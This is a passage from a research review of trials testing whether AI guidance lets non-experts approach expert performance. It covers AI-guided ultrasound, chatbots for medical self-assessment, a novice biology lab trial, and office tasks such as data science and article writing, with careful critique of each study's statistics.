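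The vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body, was much harder to image. Its diameter helps doctors judge how much fluid a patient is carrying. Nurses using HeartFocus got a usable image of it in 78.3% of patients, 20 percentage points lower than the experts' rate. The other large difference was in the apical two-chamber view, where 82.5% of the nurses' attempts were of diagnostic quality, compared with 98.3% of the experts'.

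Across all ten views combined, the HeartFocus nurses produced a diagnostic-quality clip in 2,168 of 2,400 attempts (90.3%) and the experts in 2,381 (99.2%). The nurses missed about a tenth of the views but still scored 100% on the main questions, presumably because several views show the same chamber. The nurses took 23.6 minutes per patient on average. Trost and colleagues did not time the experts but expect they were faster.

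The HeartFocus figures are all higher than the Caption Guidance figures, but that isn't enough to rank the two products. Heavier patients are harder to scan, and a third of the patients in the Caption Guidance trial were obese, compared with about a fifth in the HeartFocus trial. Weight can't explain the whole difference, because the HeartFocus nurses also did better with obese patients (for the vena cava, 74% against 53%). Different cardiologists also judged the two sets of scans, so some of the difference may come from their standards.

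DESKi, which makes HeartFocus, paid for the trial. Four of the eleven authors work for DESKi, and two of them are co-founders who own part of the company. Blinding the cardiologists protects the scores from this conflict of interest, but not the choice of questions or patients. The patients were already due for a heart scan at one of two large teaching hospitals, and the trial excluded anyone with a known chest deformity that would hide a view.

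### Automatic recording as a quality gate

The HeartFocus nurses recorded 2,362 of the 2,400 clips. They could save a clip through automatic recording, a "best-effort" option that saved the best clip so far, or manual recording. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Way of recording | Share of clips | Diagnostic quality | Poor clips (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
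| Automatic | 67.4% | 99.7% | 5 |
| Best effort | 21.3% | 93.9% | 31 |
| Manual | 11.3% | 40.5% | 159 |

Manual recordings made up about a ninth of all clips but about four fifths of the poor ones. Only about five of the nearly 1,600 clips that the software recorded automatically were poor, so a clinic could reasonably trust an automatically recorded clip.

The manual figure doesn't show how well nurses do without the AI's judgement. Nurses had little reason to record by hand when the software had already saved a good clip, so the manual clips probably come mostly from the hardest views and patients. The experts obtained nearly all of those views, however, so few were impossible.

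How a clip was recorded is therefore useful information. A clinic could have a sonographer repeat any important view that a nurse had to save manually, though Trost and colleagues did not test this rule. The gate has limits even when it works well. Elnaeem warns that an automated quality meter doesn't guarantee that a view is adequate for every diagnostic question, and that the software may do worse on patients with obesity or unusual anatomy.

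### Lungs, and clinics far from a hospital

Lung scans are more standardised than heart scans. The operator places the probe on fixed zones across the chest and looks mainly for patterns such as B-lines, bright vertical streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs. In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*, Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025) tested software that guides the operator through eight zones, records automatically and marks the B-lines. At four clinical sites, medical assistants, respiratory therapists and nurses used it to scan 176 patients who were short of breath, and lung ultrasound experts scanned the same patients without AI. Five readers who did not know who had made each scan rated 98.3% of the guided scans as being of diagnostic quality. The difference from the experts was 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 5.0), which could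 easily be due to chance.

Results were much worse in rural Australia, where sonographers are scarce and guidance would be most useful. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, followed six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers in two rural towns and four remote communities. None had scanned a heart before. They had online lessons, a day of hands-on training and help over video on request. Like the nurses in the trial by Narang and colleagues, they used Caption's software. Of 181 patients, 72% had diagnostic images through the parasternal window, 55% through the apical window, and only 45% (81 patients) through both.

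A window passed if at least half of its images were good enough, which is not an especially demanding standard. The exact percentages are uncertain because one senior sonographer scored all the images and agreed only moderately with a second reader who rated 126 scans. Even so, the apical result is far below the 82.5% to 96.2% that the HeartFocus nurses achieved on individual apical views.

Wright and colleagues suggest two explanations. Their operators had no sonographers or cardiologists nearby to learn from, and their patients were people in the community with symptoms, who had not already been found easy to scan. Larger patients were especially difficult to scan through the apical window. The amount of training may matter too. In a study by Mears and colleagues, summarised by Wright and colleagues, 42 operators in a neurological intensive care unit had a ten-minute lesson on a Caption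 system. Only 51% of their images in the main parasternal view and 28% in the apical two-chamber view were interpretable.

Wright and colleagues conclude that, for now, guided scanning is better used when no sonographer is available than as a routine replacement for sonographers. They also see a use in triage, where a normal scan could rule out some patients and anyone with a suspected problem would get a full examination.

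### Did the Australian operators improve with practice?

The abstract of the Australian study by Wright and colleagues reports a learning curve. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. After adjustment for the patients' sex, body size and blood pressure, the odds of a complete scan (diagnostic through both windows) were 2.86 times as high from an operator's eleventh scan onwards as in the first ten. They were 3.58 times as high for operators who did at least 20 scans, and 3.85 times as high for doctors.

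These calculations treat the 181 scans as independent, but ten people made them, and some made many more than others. Suppose one skilled operator scans 80 patients and gets a complete scan in 60%, four weaker operators scan ten patients each and succeed in 30%, and nobody improves with practice. Among everyone's first ten scans, 18 of 50 (36%) are complete. The skilled operator makes all 70 later scans and completes 60% of them. The odds ratio for later scans is about 2.7, close to the one in the study, and it comes entirely from who did the later scans.

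Wright and colleagues checked for this with a model that gives each operator their own baseline, and the learning curve disappeared. The odds ratio was 0.71 for the number of scans (confidence interval 0.48 to 1.06) and 0.47 for being a doctor (0.10 to 2.21). If anything, these estimates are in the opposite direction from the earlier ones.

This leaves little support for the paper's conclusion that operators in rural practice have a longer learning curve, but it doesn't prove that practice is useless. Doctors made 110 of the 181 scans, so experience and profession overlapped too much for the model to separate them well, and Wright and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. In the trial by Narang and colleagues, where every nurse made exactly 30 scans, quality also stayed about the same. Images of the right ventricle were adequate in 95% of the nurses' first ten scans, 90% of the next ten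 and 92.5% of the last ten.

### The same task with and without guidance

None of the trials by Narang, Trost, Baloescu and their colleagues compared guided novices with unaided ones, so it is unknown how much of the gap to expert quality the software closed. Trost and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that unaided novices need more training and produce worse images, but they give no figure. For the vena cava, HeartFocus closed 77% of the gap if nurses could have obtained a usable image in 10% of patients unaided, but 48% if they could have done so in 60%.

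A small experiment made this comparison for one difficult view of the heart. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, recruited 14 novices, mostly first-year emergency doctors, and 10 colleagues with more experience. After a ten-minute lecture and ten minutes of hands-on teaching for the novices, everyone scanned three volunteers with and without the AI, in random order. The software labelled the parts of the heart, graded the image and suggested movements.

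The novices took longer with the AI, a median of 136 seconds against 75, and their images were not clearly better. All the essential structures were visible in 57% of their clips with the AI and 59% without. The angle was correct in 26% of clips with the AI and 17% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI did help the experienced doctors, raising the share of their clips at the correct angle from 37% to 60%. Lenning and colleagues suspect that the novices didn't yet have the hand skills to carry out the AI's suggestions. This would fit with the better results of nurses who had practised on several patients first, but with only 14 novices the experiment could also have missed a real benefit.

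*Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the design on a view of the upper right abdomen that emergency doctors use to look for internal bleeding. This software labelled organs and graded images but did not suggest movements. With it, novices again took longer (85 seconds against 53) and did not get better images.

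Randomised trials in which one group used the AI during the test have been more favourable. *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* (Shittu and Quaye, 2025) reviews a trial by Karni and colleagues in which 48 medical students scanned with or without live feedback. The guided students succeeded with 88% of apical views and the others with 76%, though guided examinations took 53 seconds longer. In a trial by Chiu and colleagues, 30 nurses and emergency technicians scanned the abdominal view, and the median quality score was 5 out of 5 with the AI and 4 without. Guidance, or even just a live grade, can therefore help beginners, but the gains are much smaller than a score near 100% might suggest, because beginners often succeed without it.

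*Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that addressed a different question. For two weeks, 38 Stanford residents (doctors in specialist training) carried a handheld ultrasound device on the wards. Half of them, chosen at random, had a device with UltraSight, another guidance program. Both groups used their devices only about five times. The researchers then tested everyone on the same volunteer with a different brand of device.

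| | With guidance during the two weeks | Without guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for five views, before | 239 s | 264 s |
| Time for five views, after | 151 s | 267 s |
| Image quality out of 25, before | 13 | 11 |
| Image quality out of 25, after | 15 | 11 |

All figures are medians, and only 33 of the 38 residents took the final test. The difference in speed is large, but the difference in quality is less clear because the guided group's median was already two points higher at the start. That initial difference was not statistically significant.

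The final test used another device, so the trial measures carry-over, meaning how well residents scan without the AI after working with it. The results suggest that a little guided practice teaches skills that last at least until the end of a two-week rotation. They don't show how good the residents' scans were while the guidance was on.

### From an adequate image to a correct diagnosis

Most of these studies assess image quality, but an adequate image can still lead to the wrong reading. Narang and colleagues had their cardiologists interpret the nurses' and the sonographers' scans of the same patients. The two readings of left ventricular size agreed in 95.7% of patients, but agreement was easy because most patients had a normal left ventricle. The cardiologists judged the ventricle enlarged in 27 patients from the sonographers' scans, but judged 8 of those 27 normal or borderline from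 the nurses' scans. In one other patient, they judged it enlarged only from the nurse's scan. They also found an enlarged left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, in 52 patients from the sonographers' scans, but called 18 of these normal from the nurses' scans.

Some of these differences must come from the cardiologists, who don't always agree even on the same image. But random inconsistency should produce errors in both directions, and a split of eight to one looks more like a tendency for the nurses' images to make an enlarged heart look normal. The 99.6% agreement on fluid around the heart is even less informative, because only three patients had it on the sonographers' scans. Wright and colleagues mistakenly present some of these agreement rates in a table as rates of adequate images, which is one reason papers give different figures for the Caption Guidance trial.

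In all three hospital trials, the non-experts did only the scanning, and an expert still interpreted the images. Some systems also automate part of the interpretation. Shittu and Quaye describe a clinic study by Huang and colleagues in which software estimated from a novice's scans how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. It detected 84.6% of patients whose hearts were pumping too weakly. In an intensive care study by Gallant and colleagues, similar software detected only 56% to 70% of patients with markedly weak hearts, even though 96% of the novices' attempts had produced a diagnostic view.

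There is even less evidence on what happens to patients. In the study by Mears and colleagues, 37.3% of the scans changed how doctors treated the patient, most often the fluids they gave. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the scans made patients better off. Huh and Park looked for studies of patient outcomes across guided scans of the heart, lungs and abdomen, and rated that evidence "not yet" available.

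## What happens when the worker has to ask a chatbot for instructions

Ultrasound software analyzes the image directly, so the nurse never has to explain what is going wrong. A general chatbot receives only what the worker types, says or photographs. The worker has to decide when to ask, what to mention and whether to believe the reply. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting the instruction one needs from a chatbot by asking the right question with the right details.

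### Five links

Suppose a warehouse worker has to fix a label printer that has started to smudge. For a chatbot to help, five things have to happen:

1. The worker notices the problem, ideally before printing 500 bad labels.
2. The worker describes it, including the details that matter, such as the printer model and the new roll of labels that went in this morning.
3. The chatbot gives a correct answer.
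4. The worker recognises the answer as correct, or picks it out from several suggestions.
5. The worker carries it out by hand.

The printer gets fixed only if all five links hold, so the chance of a fix is the product of each link's chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. If each of these is 80%, the chance of a fix is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A chatbot that never made a mistake would raise this only to 41%, because the other four links would stay at 80%. To reach 80% overall, every link would have to hold about 96% of the time.

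Guidance with sensors does better in this calculation because it removes steps. A nurse following HeartFocus doesn't have to describe anything or choose between suggestions. If the software did the noticing, describing and choosing perfectly, the two remaining steps, at 80% each, would give 64% overall.

This calculation assumes a single attempt. A worker who can see that the label still smudges can ask again, and if each attempt independently has a 33% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed about 70% of the time. Retrying only works if the worker can see the failure and it does little harm, so someone deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance may not get a second attempt.

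### Members of the public with medical symptoms

The best evidence on where this process fails comes from an Oxford experiment on medical self-assessment. A person choosing between a pharmacy and an ambulance is in the same position as a worker with a question outside their training. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

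The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the chatbots the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that the chatbot users had. Measured by the gap closed, the chatbots' contribution was therefore negative compared with ordinary web search.

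Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots had mentioned, which shows how much was lost at each stage.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

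The drop between the first two rows comes mainly from participants' poor descriptions. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and in 9 of those the participant never added more symptoms. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

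The drop between the last two rows is about as large, and it happened after the right condition had already appeared on the screen. Chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. At least two participants seem to have judged the suggestions by how the chatbot sounded. One said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

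The scoring probably exaggerates the gap a little. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours a chatbot that offers several conditions over a person who writes down one.

Results for the course of action were less dramatic. The chatbots alone were right in 56.3% of cases, and people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The chatbots' own answers were part of the problem here, since a participant who repeated them exactly would still have been wrong nearly half the time.

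Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the 1,298 participants with a language model playing the patient, to see whether a developer could find these problems without recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did, and they found different scenarios hard. Scores on medical exam questions didn't predict the participants' results either.

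The experiment has two important limits. It ran in the autumn of 2024, so all three chatbots are now old. Participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them, and it isn't obvious whether that made them do better or worse than real patients would. A person in pain knows more about their symptoms than a short text can tell them, but may also be frightened, tired or in a hurry.

### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

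Doctors ask questions because they don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter. A chatbot could do the same, which would spare users much of the work of deciding what to describe. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested whether models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked such questions (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and reveal the danger later. In one, a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which together suggest a life-threatening emergency.

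In 9 of 12 runs (four cases with each of three models), the first reply gave home care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the vomiting patient, all three models gave home care advice and listed warning signs, but none asked about long-term illness or regular medication. The fourth case opened with "chest hurt", and all three models began with emergency warnings and asked questions. Premature advice was therefore most common when the patient's first message sounded harmless.

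Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. The number of runs in which a model gave advice before asking questions fell from 9 of 12 to none. But only one of the three models now asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, so the instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than it led the models to ask about the decisive fact. The demonstration ran each of four cases once per model, and because the patients were scripted, it can't show what real patients would do after reading the reply.

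A much larger study of real symptoms supports having the chatbot lead. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a Google chatbot through the Fitbit app to 13,917 people, who described their own symptoms to one of five versions assigned at random. One version let the user steer, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses. The researchers checked these lists against diagnoses some participants said they had received from a health professional. The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version that let users steer. A fixed set of questions from medical training did about as well as letting the model choose its own (77.5% against 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance).

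Doctors who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists were less accurate than the chatbot, though they couldn't ask the patient anything further. This is good evidence that the chatbot answered well given what people had told it. It doesn't show what people then did with the answers, and in the Oxford experiment half of the correct suggestions were lost at that stage.

Another Google experiment, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared two chatbots built on the same model for people preparing for a doctor's appointment. One followed a set sequence, gathering background and then building a list of questions for the doctor, while the other was minimally prompted. The 802 participants benefited more from the structured version. Their ratings of the conversations had no significant correlation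 with clinicians' ratings, so satisfaction may be a poor way to judge whether novices got good help.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Laboratory work, unlike medical self-assessment, also requires people to carry out the instructions by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this step, run by a research group called Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The tasks required skills that could be misused, because the trial was meant to test whether chatbots make such work accessible to beginners.

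For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no protocol, and trained them only in safety. A random half could use the web, including YouTube, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading chatbots of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally screen risky biology questions. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using chatbots before the random assignment. The people grading the samples did not know which group had produced them.

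| Outcome | With chatbots (77 people) | Web only (76 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the full core workflow | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The researchers found no benefit from the chatbot on the full workflow, which they had chosen in advance as their main test. In cell culture, which means growing living cells in dishes, the difference was close to significant (P = 0.059, on a test that looked only for a benefit). Chatbot users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

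Because so few people finished the workflow, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. It estimates that someone with chatbots is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 times as likely, or about a quarter less likely, to 2.62 times as likely.

Chatbot users got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. People can only reach a late step by passing the early ones, so an early lead carries through to later steps, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. It still suggests that chatbots helped people get started.

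The main result is also weak evidence that chatbots are useless. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% with the web and 40.4% with chatbots. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Between the second week and the eighth, chatbot users became less convinced that the AI was helping them, while web users became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration is better than text for teaching skills such as sterile handling or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A chatbot can analyze a photograph of the cells, but 40% of chatbot users never uploaded an image.

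The trial's results differ greatly from the models' own test scores. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers recalled that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts had written such questions with the relevant details included, whereas a beginner has to work out which details are relevant.

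### Were the hands or the answers to blame?

Many readers took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only from practice. The original figures for one task seemed to support this. Participants began that task by choosing which of the supplied materials to combine, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the chatbot group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials. The researchers originally recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 succeeded in the end.

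Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They found that many of the 56 people had hedged by requesting several sets of materials and had then used a wrong one. Counting the materials people used in their last attempt gives a different result.

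| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested materials | 60 | |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

More than half of the participants who had everything right on paper failed at the bench (17 people), so manual skill was still a serious obstacle. But nearly twice as many (31) had already made mistakes that meant the practical work could not succeed. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the chatbots often gave wrong advice at this earlier stage, and did much worse when participants asked poor questions. This was not visible in the record of 56 correct requests.

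If all 60 had used the right materials and method and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. The counts cover only the chatbot group, so they don't show whether web users chose better or worse.

### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they suggest that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Better models give better answers, and they also seem to help workers describe the problem, if they cope better with a badly worded question. Any benefit to beginners' work at the bench is still a prediction, because the improvement was found by testing the models' advice, not by watching new beginners follow it.

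Tasks done entirely on a screen give a preview of how well workers use a chatbot, without the added difficulty of manual work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to several leading chatbots did better than beginners without them on 7 of 8 sets of biology problems. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. But the chatbots often did better alone than the beginners did with them, so the beginners were still losing something in how they asked questions and chose among answers. Beginners with chatbots were also significantly more confident than those without, across all the tasks.

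Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* is more optimistic. It describes internal studies by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which beginners with a chatbot managed difficult work in physical laboratories. The institute also found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. These findings don't strictly contradict Hong and colleagues, because some of their beginners succeeded too. Comparing the two would require the institute's success rates for people with and without a chatbot.

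### Skill at asking

If so much depends on describing a problem and judging the reply, some people should get far more out of the same chatbot than others. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested this with 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers. The students had three days to learn how large language models work, with at least three hours of study a day. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. Everyone then took a multiple-choice exam and could bring a page of notes.

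The ChatGPT group scored 0.56 out of 1 on average and the other group 0.48. Students with better grades or more prior knowledge of the subject did not gain more from ChatGPT than other students. The gain was predicted by a skill that Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the ability to write a precise request, check and filter the reply, and refine both over several rounds. Among the students who knew least at the start, those with a high level of this skill gained a lot from ChatGPT and those with a low level gained much less.

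This matches the Oxford conversations well, but the measurement is shaky. The paper lists the skill among the things students rated themselves on in a survey, but elsewhere describes it as inferred from behaviour by the researchers. A self-rating might reflect confidence as much as ability. The students were also studying chatbots, so their skill with them is harder to separate from knowledge of the material than it would be in a course on tax law. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 from the group with it, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

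Anand and Idan also gave some of the beginners in the ChatGPT group a conceptual map, which listed the essential topics in a recommended order. Beginners with a map scored 0.45 on average, against 0.38 for those without one, and their scores varied less (standard deviation 0.14 against 0.22). The map seemed to help most when beginners were least skilled at asking questions. Both the higher average and this pattern were only weakly significant (P between 0.05 and 0.10), so they need repeating. A plausible explanation is that beginners can't ask about topics they have never heard of, and the map listed those topics.

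More time with the chatbot did not improve results. Another group of beginners, who had to study four hours a day instead of three, scored 0.37. In the laboratory trial, people who used the chatbots more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Anand and Idan recommend giving workers 60 to 90 minutes of training in asking questions and checking answers, but their experiment did not include this training. The laboratory participants who struggled to get accurate answers had already had four hours of it.

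## Office work outside one's own field

In office work, a chatbot can write the code or the paragraph itself, so the worker no longer has to carry out each instruction by hand. The worker still has to describe the task and judge the reply, which is hard in an unfamiliar field. Three randomised trials studied management consultants doing data science, German IT apprentices doing engineers' work, and employees of a trading company writing web articles. On some of these tasks, non-experts with AI matched specialists or came close. On one task, the AI made almost no difference to the quality of their work.

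### Consultants doing data science

The BCG Henderson Institute's claim that workers with AI can approximate experts comes from an experiment at BCG in the spring of 2024. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, is the newest account of the experiment, and their earlier version, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, has the detailed tables. They randomly assigned 986 BCG consultants to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or web resources such as Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each group had about 20 minutes of training in its own tools. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

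Each consultant got two of three tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding:** write Python code to clean and combine two datasets, then name the five customers with the highest average cost.
- **Statistics:** find the errors in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples will take out a mortgage, interpret plots and calculate probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past international football results to measure how predictable each match was.

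The designers, who included OpenAI researchers, chose tasks that GPT-4 would get wrong if a consultant simply gave them to it. The scores in the table show how many percentage points the consultants fell below the data scientists' average, which is set to zero.

| Task | With web resources | With ChatGPT | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 | 78% |
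| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 | 62% |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 | 40% |

The last column measures the gap from web search, so the shares would probably be higher against people with no help at all.

The data scientists still did better overall. On coding, the consultants with ChatGPT scored 14 points lower, with a margin of error from 30 points below the data scientists to 2 above. Wiles and colleagues judged the two groups equal on coding in the earlier version of their paper because the difference was not statistically significant, but the consultants could still have been far behind. In the newer version, they reject the claim that the consultants performed as well as the experts.

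The coding score also gives credit for partly correct work. The researchers had planned to count only fully correct answers, but only five of the 167 consultants who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT (about 3%) produced one, and nobody without it did. They instead used the share of the ten necessary steps that each person got right. An employer who needed the right list of customers would therefore rarely have got it.

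The prediction task had no single right answer, so each answer's score was its distance from the closest answer by a data scientist. A good but unusual solution would therefore have lost points.

Whether workers matched the data scientists depended heavily on their coding experience. Each cell below gives the score with web resources, then the score with ChatGPT. The first two rows are calculated from the published regression estimates.

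| Experience before the trial | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never coded | −71 → −16 | −45 → −14 | −43 → −34 |
| Knew the basics | −64 → −22 | −35 → −19 | −43 → −29 |
| Competent coder | −56 → −5 | −21 → −5 | −47 → −20 |

On coding and statistics, competent coders with ChatGPT came within 5 points of the data scientists. People who had never coded gained even more from ChatGPT but ended up further behind because they had started lower. On the prediction task, people who had never coded gained only 9 points, which could easily be chance, while competent coders gained 27, and neither group closed the gap with the data scientists.

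Only 487 of the 986 consultants submitted work for both of their tasks, and 413 of the others never started. Dropout was similar in the two groups. When Wiles and colleagues recalculated the gains under the most and least favourable assumptions about who had left, the coding gain stayed between 47 and 56 points and the prediction gain between 16 and 20, so dropout is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. The sample still limits whom the results describe, because everyone in the trial had volunteered for a study of AI and new skills, and among those who started, the people who later dropped out were less often proficient coders (about 21% against 31%).

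After the tasks, the consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. Those who had used it for the tasks did no better than those who had used the web. For example, 35% of each group correctly answered a question about filtering rows in Python. The quiz was too short to detect small gains, and 91% of the web group already knew the chance of getting three heads in a row. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

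The consultants who used ChatGPT also overestimated it more than the web group did. The researchers asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven new problems. It almost always failed four of them, such as finding the best next move in a game of tic-tac-toe. The web group gave it a 65% to 75% chance of solving those four, and the ChatGPT group's estimates were 5 to 10 percentage points higher. The groups were equally confident on two of the three problems that GPT-4 could solve.

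### Apprentices doing engineers' work

The German apprentices in the trial by Brosch and colleagues had training much closer to their tasks. They attended twelve vocational schools in six states and were training as application developers or system specialists. Each did one task at the level of their final examination and two beyond the curriculum. The harder tasks resembled the work of software or network engineers in their first jobs. BIBB's *KI erweitert das Aufgabenspektrum angehender IT-Fachkräfte*, a press release from Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training, gives the examples of developing algorithms that predict purchases and planning a move to cloud computing. The trial's registered plan, *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), set 20 minutes per task and provided GPT-4o and GPT-5.

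ChatGPT raised the apprentices' scores by 44 percentage points on the examination-level task and by 26 to 31 points on the two harder tasks. Brosch and colleagues describe gains of this size as roughly doubling performance, so the apprentices with AI probably earned only 50% to 60% of the points on the harder tasks. The study did not include experts, so it is unknown how much ChatGPT narrowed the gap between them and the apprentices.

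Some of the gain came from apprentices attempting tasks they would otherwise have left blank, especially those the unaided group found hardest. But among apprentices who submitted an answer, the ones with AI also scored higher.

Unlike the BCG consultants, the apprentices showed some signs of having learned. On several tasks, the ChatGPT group did better than the others on the comprehension questions. The results may differ because the BCG consultants without ChatGPT could learn from tutorials and forums, while the apprentices without it had no internet. Another possible reason is that the apprentices answered their questions right after each task.

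Apprentices who rated their own AI skills above the median gained more from ChatGPT, while those with more schooling before the apprenticeship did not. This resembles Anand and Idan's finding in Texas that skill at asking predicted who benefited. But according to BIBB, the German questionnaire asked whether people could spot errors in an AI's answers as well as write helpful requests. Spotting errors in IT work partly depends on knowing IT, so the scale probably measures some knowledge of the field too.

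### Technologists and marketers writing web articles

IG Group, a British company that runs an online trading platform, publishes articles on investing, which its web analysts normally write. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment that compared 12 web analysts with 26 marketing specialists, who work in the same department but don't write articles, and 40 technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists. Everyone outlined an article's structure, keywords and main points, then wrote the article. Some participants, chosen at random, could use IG's own generative AI tools.

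IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5. The scores come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

On the outline, marketers and technologists with AI both beat the web analysts who worked without it. On the article-writing task, marketers with AI matched web analysts who also had it, but technologists did not, and AI barely changed their scores. Harvard Business Review gives the technologists' score as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives 3.42 with AI. Rand's figure fits the half-point difference from the marketers given in the same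 article, so Harvard Business Review may have swapped its two numbers, though they differ by only 0.04.

The technologists did gain speed. Rand reports that, across all participants, writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without, and outlining took 23 minutes with AI and 63 without. If the technologists saved as much time as the others, they wrote equally mediocre articles in about a quarter of the time.

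The groups were small. If the random assignment split each one in half, only about six web analysts wrote with AI, and one good writer could shift their average a lot. The marketers' tie with the analysts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The technologists' shortfall is somewhat better supported, because they fell short of both other groups.

### Why the marketers caught up and the technologists did not

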